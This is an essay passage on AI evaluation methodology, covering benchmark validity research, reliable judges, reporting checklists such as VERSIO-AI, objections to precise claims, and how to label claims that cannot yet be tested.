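A precise claim is of little use if the test behind it measures something else. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review 445 language model benchmarks to find out whether they measured what they were supposed to. About 78% defined what they were meant to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Only 53% of the papers gave evidence that the benchmark was valid, and 16% used statistical tests or uncertainty estimates when comparing results.

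A test made of convenient questions can also mislead. Bean and colleagues point out that exams taken without calculators use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a model's score on one would not predict how well the model handles larger numbers. They consider GSM8K, a well-known problem set, a generally valid test of school arithmetic. Someone who cites it as evidence of general logical reasoning needs a further argument.

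Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, compared how 56 benchmarks ranked 53 models. BBQ, a test of social bias, produced rankings closer to those of reasoning tests than to those of other bias tests. It is often the only bias test that companies report when they release a model. If a company predicted that its next model would be less biased and used BBQ to check, a better score could confirm the prediction only because the model had become better at reasoning. Desai and colleagues also found that benchmarks for the same safety concept often agreed only weakly. Some may be invalid, or they may measure different parts of a broad concept.

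*The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026), by Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind, gives two conditions for a high benchmark score to indicate wider ability. The model must not have trained on the benchmark's data, and it must have learned the concept the benchmark is meant to test. A held-out test, whose questions the organisers keep secret, helps with the first condition. Varied questions help with the second, because a shortcut that works on one kind of question may fail on another.

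Both sides should also agree on a judge and check that the judge is reliable on the material in question. Zhang used two language models as judges and sent a round to human auditors when the models disagreed on more than a quarter of it. Judges that were reliable for one imaginary world were not necessarily reliable for another.

Gringras and Salahshoor propose VERSIO-AI, a 13-item checklist, so that readers can tell what a study tested. It covers the exact model version, the dates of the tests, tools, prompts, the number of runs, and whether the conclusion matches the evidence. They would have journals reject any paper that omits one of three items:

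- the exact version of the model
- whether the claim concerns the best available models, widely used ones or a particular tier
- whether reasoning was on or off, if the model has that option

These take about two sentences. The checklist is still a proposal, and a companion document has a different rule for rejecting papers, based on the model version and the date of the tests. The date should be required under either rule, because without it readers can't tell how far the model was behind the best models of its time.

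### Objections to precise claims

A precise claim may miss what people cared about. Alexander won his bet on five pictures, but Marcus still doubted that image models had mastered composition. The two sides can reduce this risk by agreeing on several different measures and saying in advance how much each one matters. A sceptic who says beforehand that five pictures would prove little isn't moving the goalposts by saying so again afterwards. But if the sceptic can't suggest any set of results that would be enough, the problem is with the claim rather than the measures.

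Another objection is that developers will train on any target that people publish. Bean and colleagues note that this can happen without cheating, because developers naturally keep the methods that raise their scores on popular tests. The two sides can publish the type of question and the threshold but keep the questions secret. A judge can publish a hash of the questions at the start and release the questions at the end to prove that nobody changed them. Training on the target does no harm if the claim is about the target itself. For example, users benefit if a developer trains a model until it stops inventing references on new questions.

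Some disputes are about concepts, so better measurements won't end them. Nguyen argues that people who disagree about whether AI systems understand are often applying different criteria to the same facts. Some look at performance, others at internal processes, and others at whether a system's words connect to perception and action. Nguyen imagines a language with a separate word for each aspect of intelligence, which would make these debates more precise. People can get much of that benefit now by replacing "understands" with the criterion they have in mind, and they may then find that they agree about the facts.

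Evidence can't settle disagreements about values. Tests may help show whether a model has a 1% or a 0.01% chance of causing a disaster, but not what chance is acceptable or who should decide. A writer who calls a model "safe enough" should therefore give the estimated risk and the acceptable risk separately, so that readers can dispute one without the other.

### Labelling a claim that nobody can test yet

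Researchers often need to explore before they know what to predict, and some important claims have no test yet. Gupta and colleagues accept exploratory work as long as researchers don't present it as confirmation. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) uses three labels to make this distinction. A prediction is "frozen before scoring" if the researchers computed it before they had the relevant scores. An analysis is "exploratory" if they had not fixed a rule for deciding the result, and "post hoc" if they formulated the statement after seeing the result. The paper also reports every preregistered prediction that failed.

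A claim about the future needs a fuller label. It should say why nobody can test the claim now, what the claim rests on, which earlier observations would make it more or less likely, and when its author will look at it again. For example, a pessimist could write:

> The claim that a superintelligence built by present methods would kill everyone is not yet testable. I give it a probability of 60%, based on arguments about how training shapes a system's aims. I would lower that to 40% if the same alignment methods kept working through three large increases in capability, and raise it to 70% if they failed at the next one. I will review this estimate in December 2027.

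An optimist could use the same label for the claim that developers will fix every dangerous flaw in time. If there is still no test by the review date, the author can renew the label but should keep the old one visible, so that readers can see how often the author has put off the test and whether the conditions have changed.
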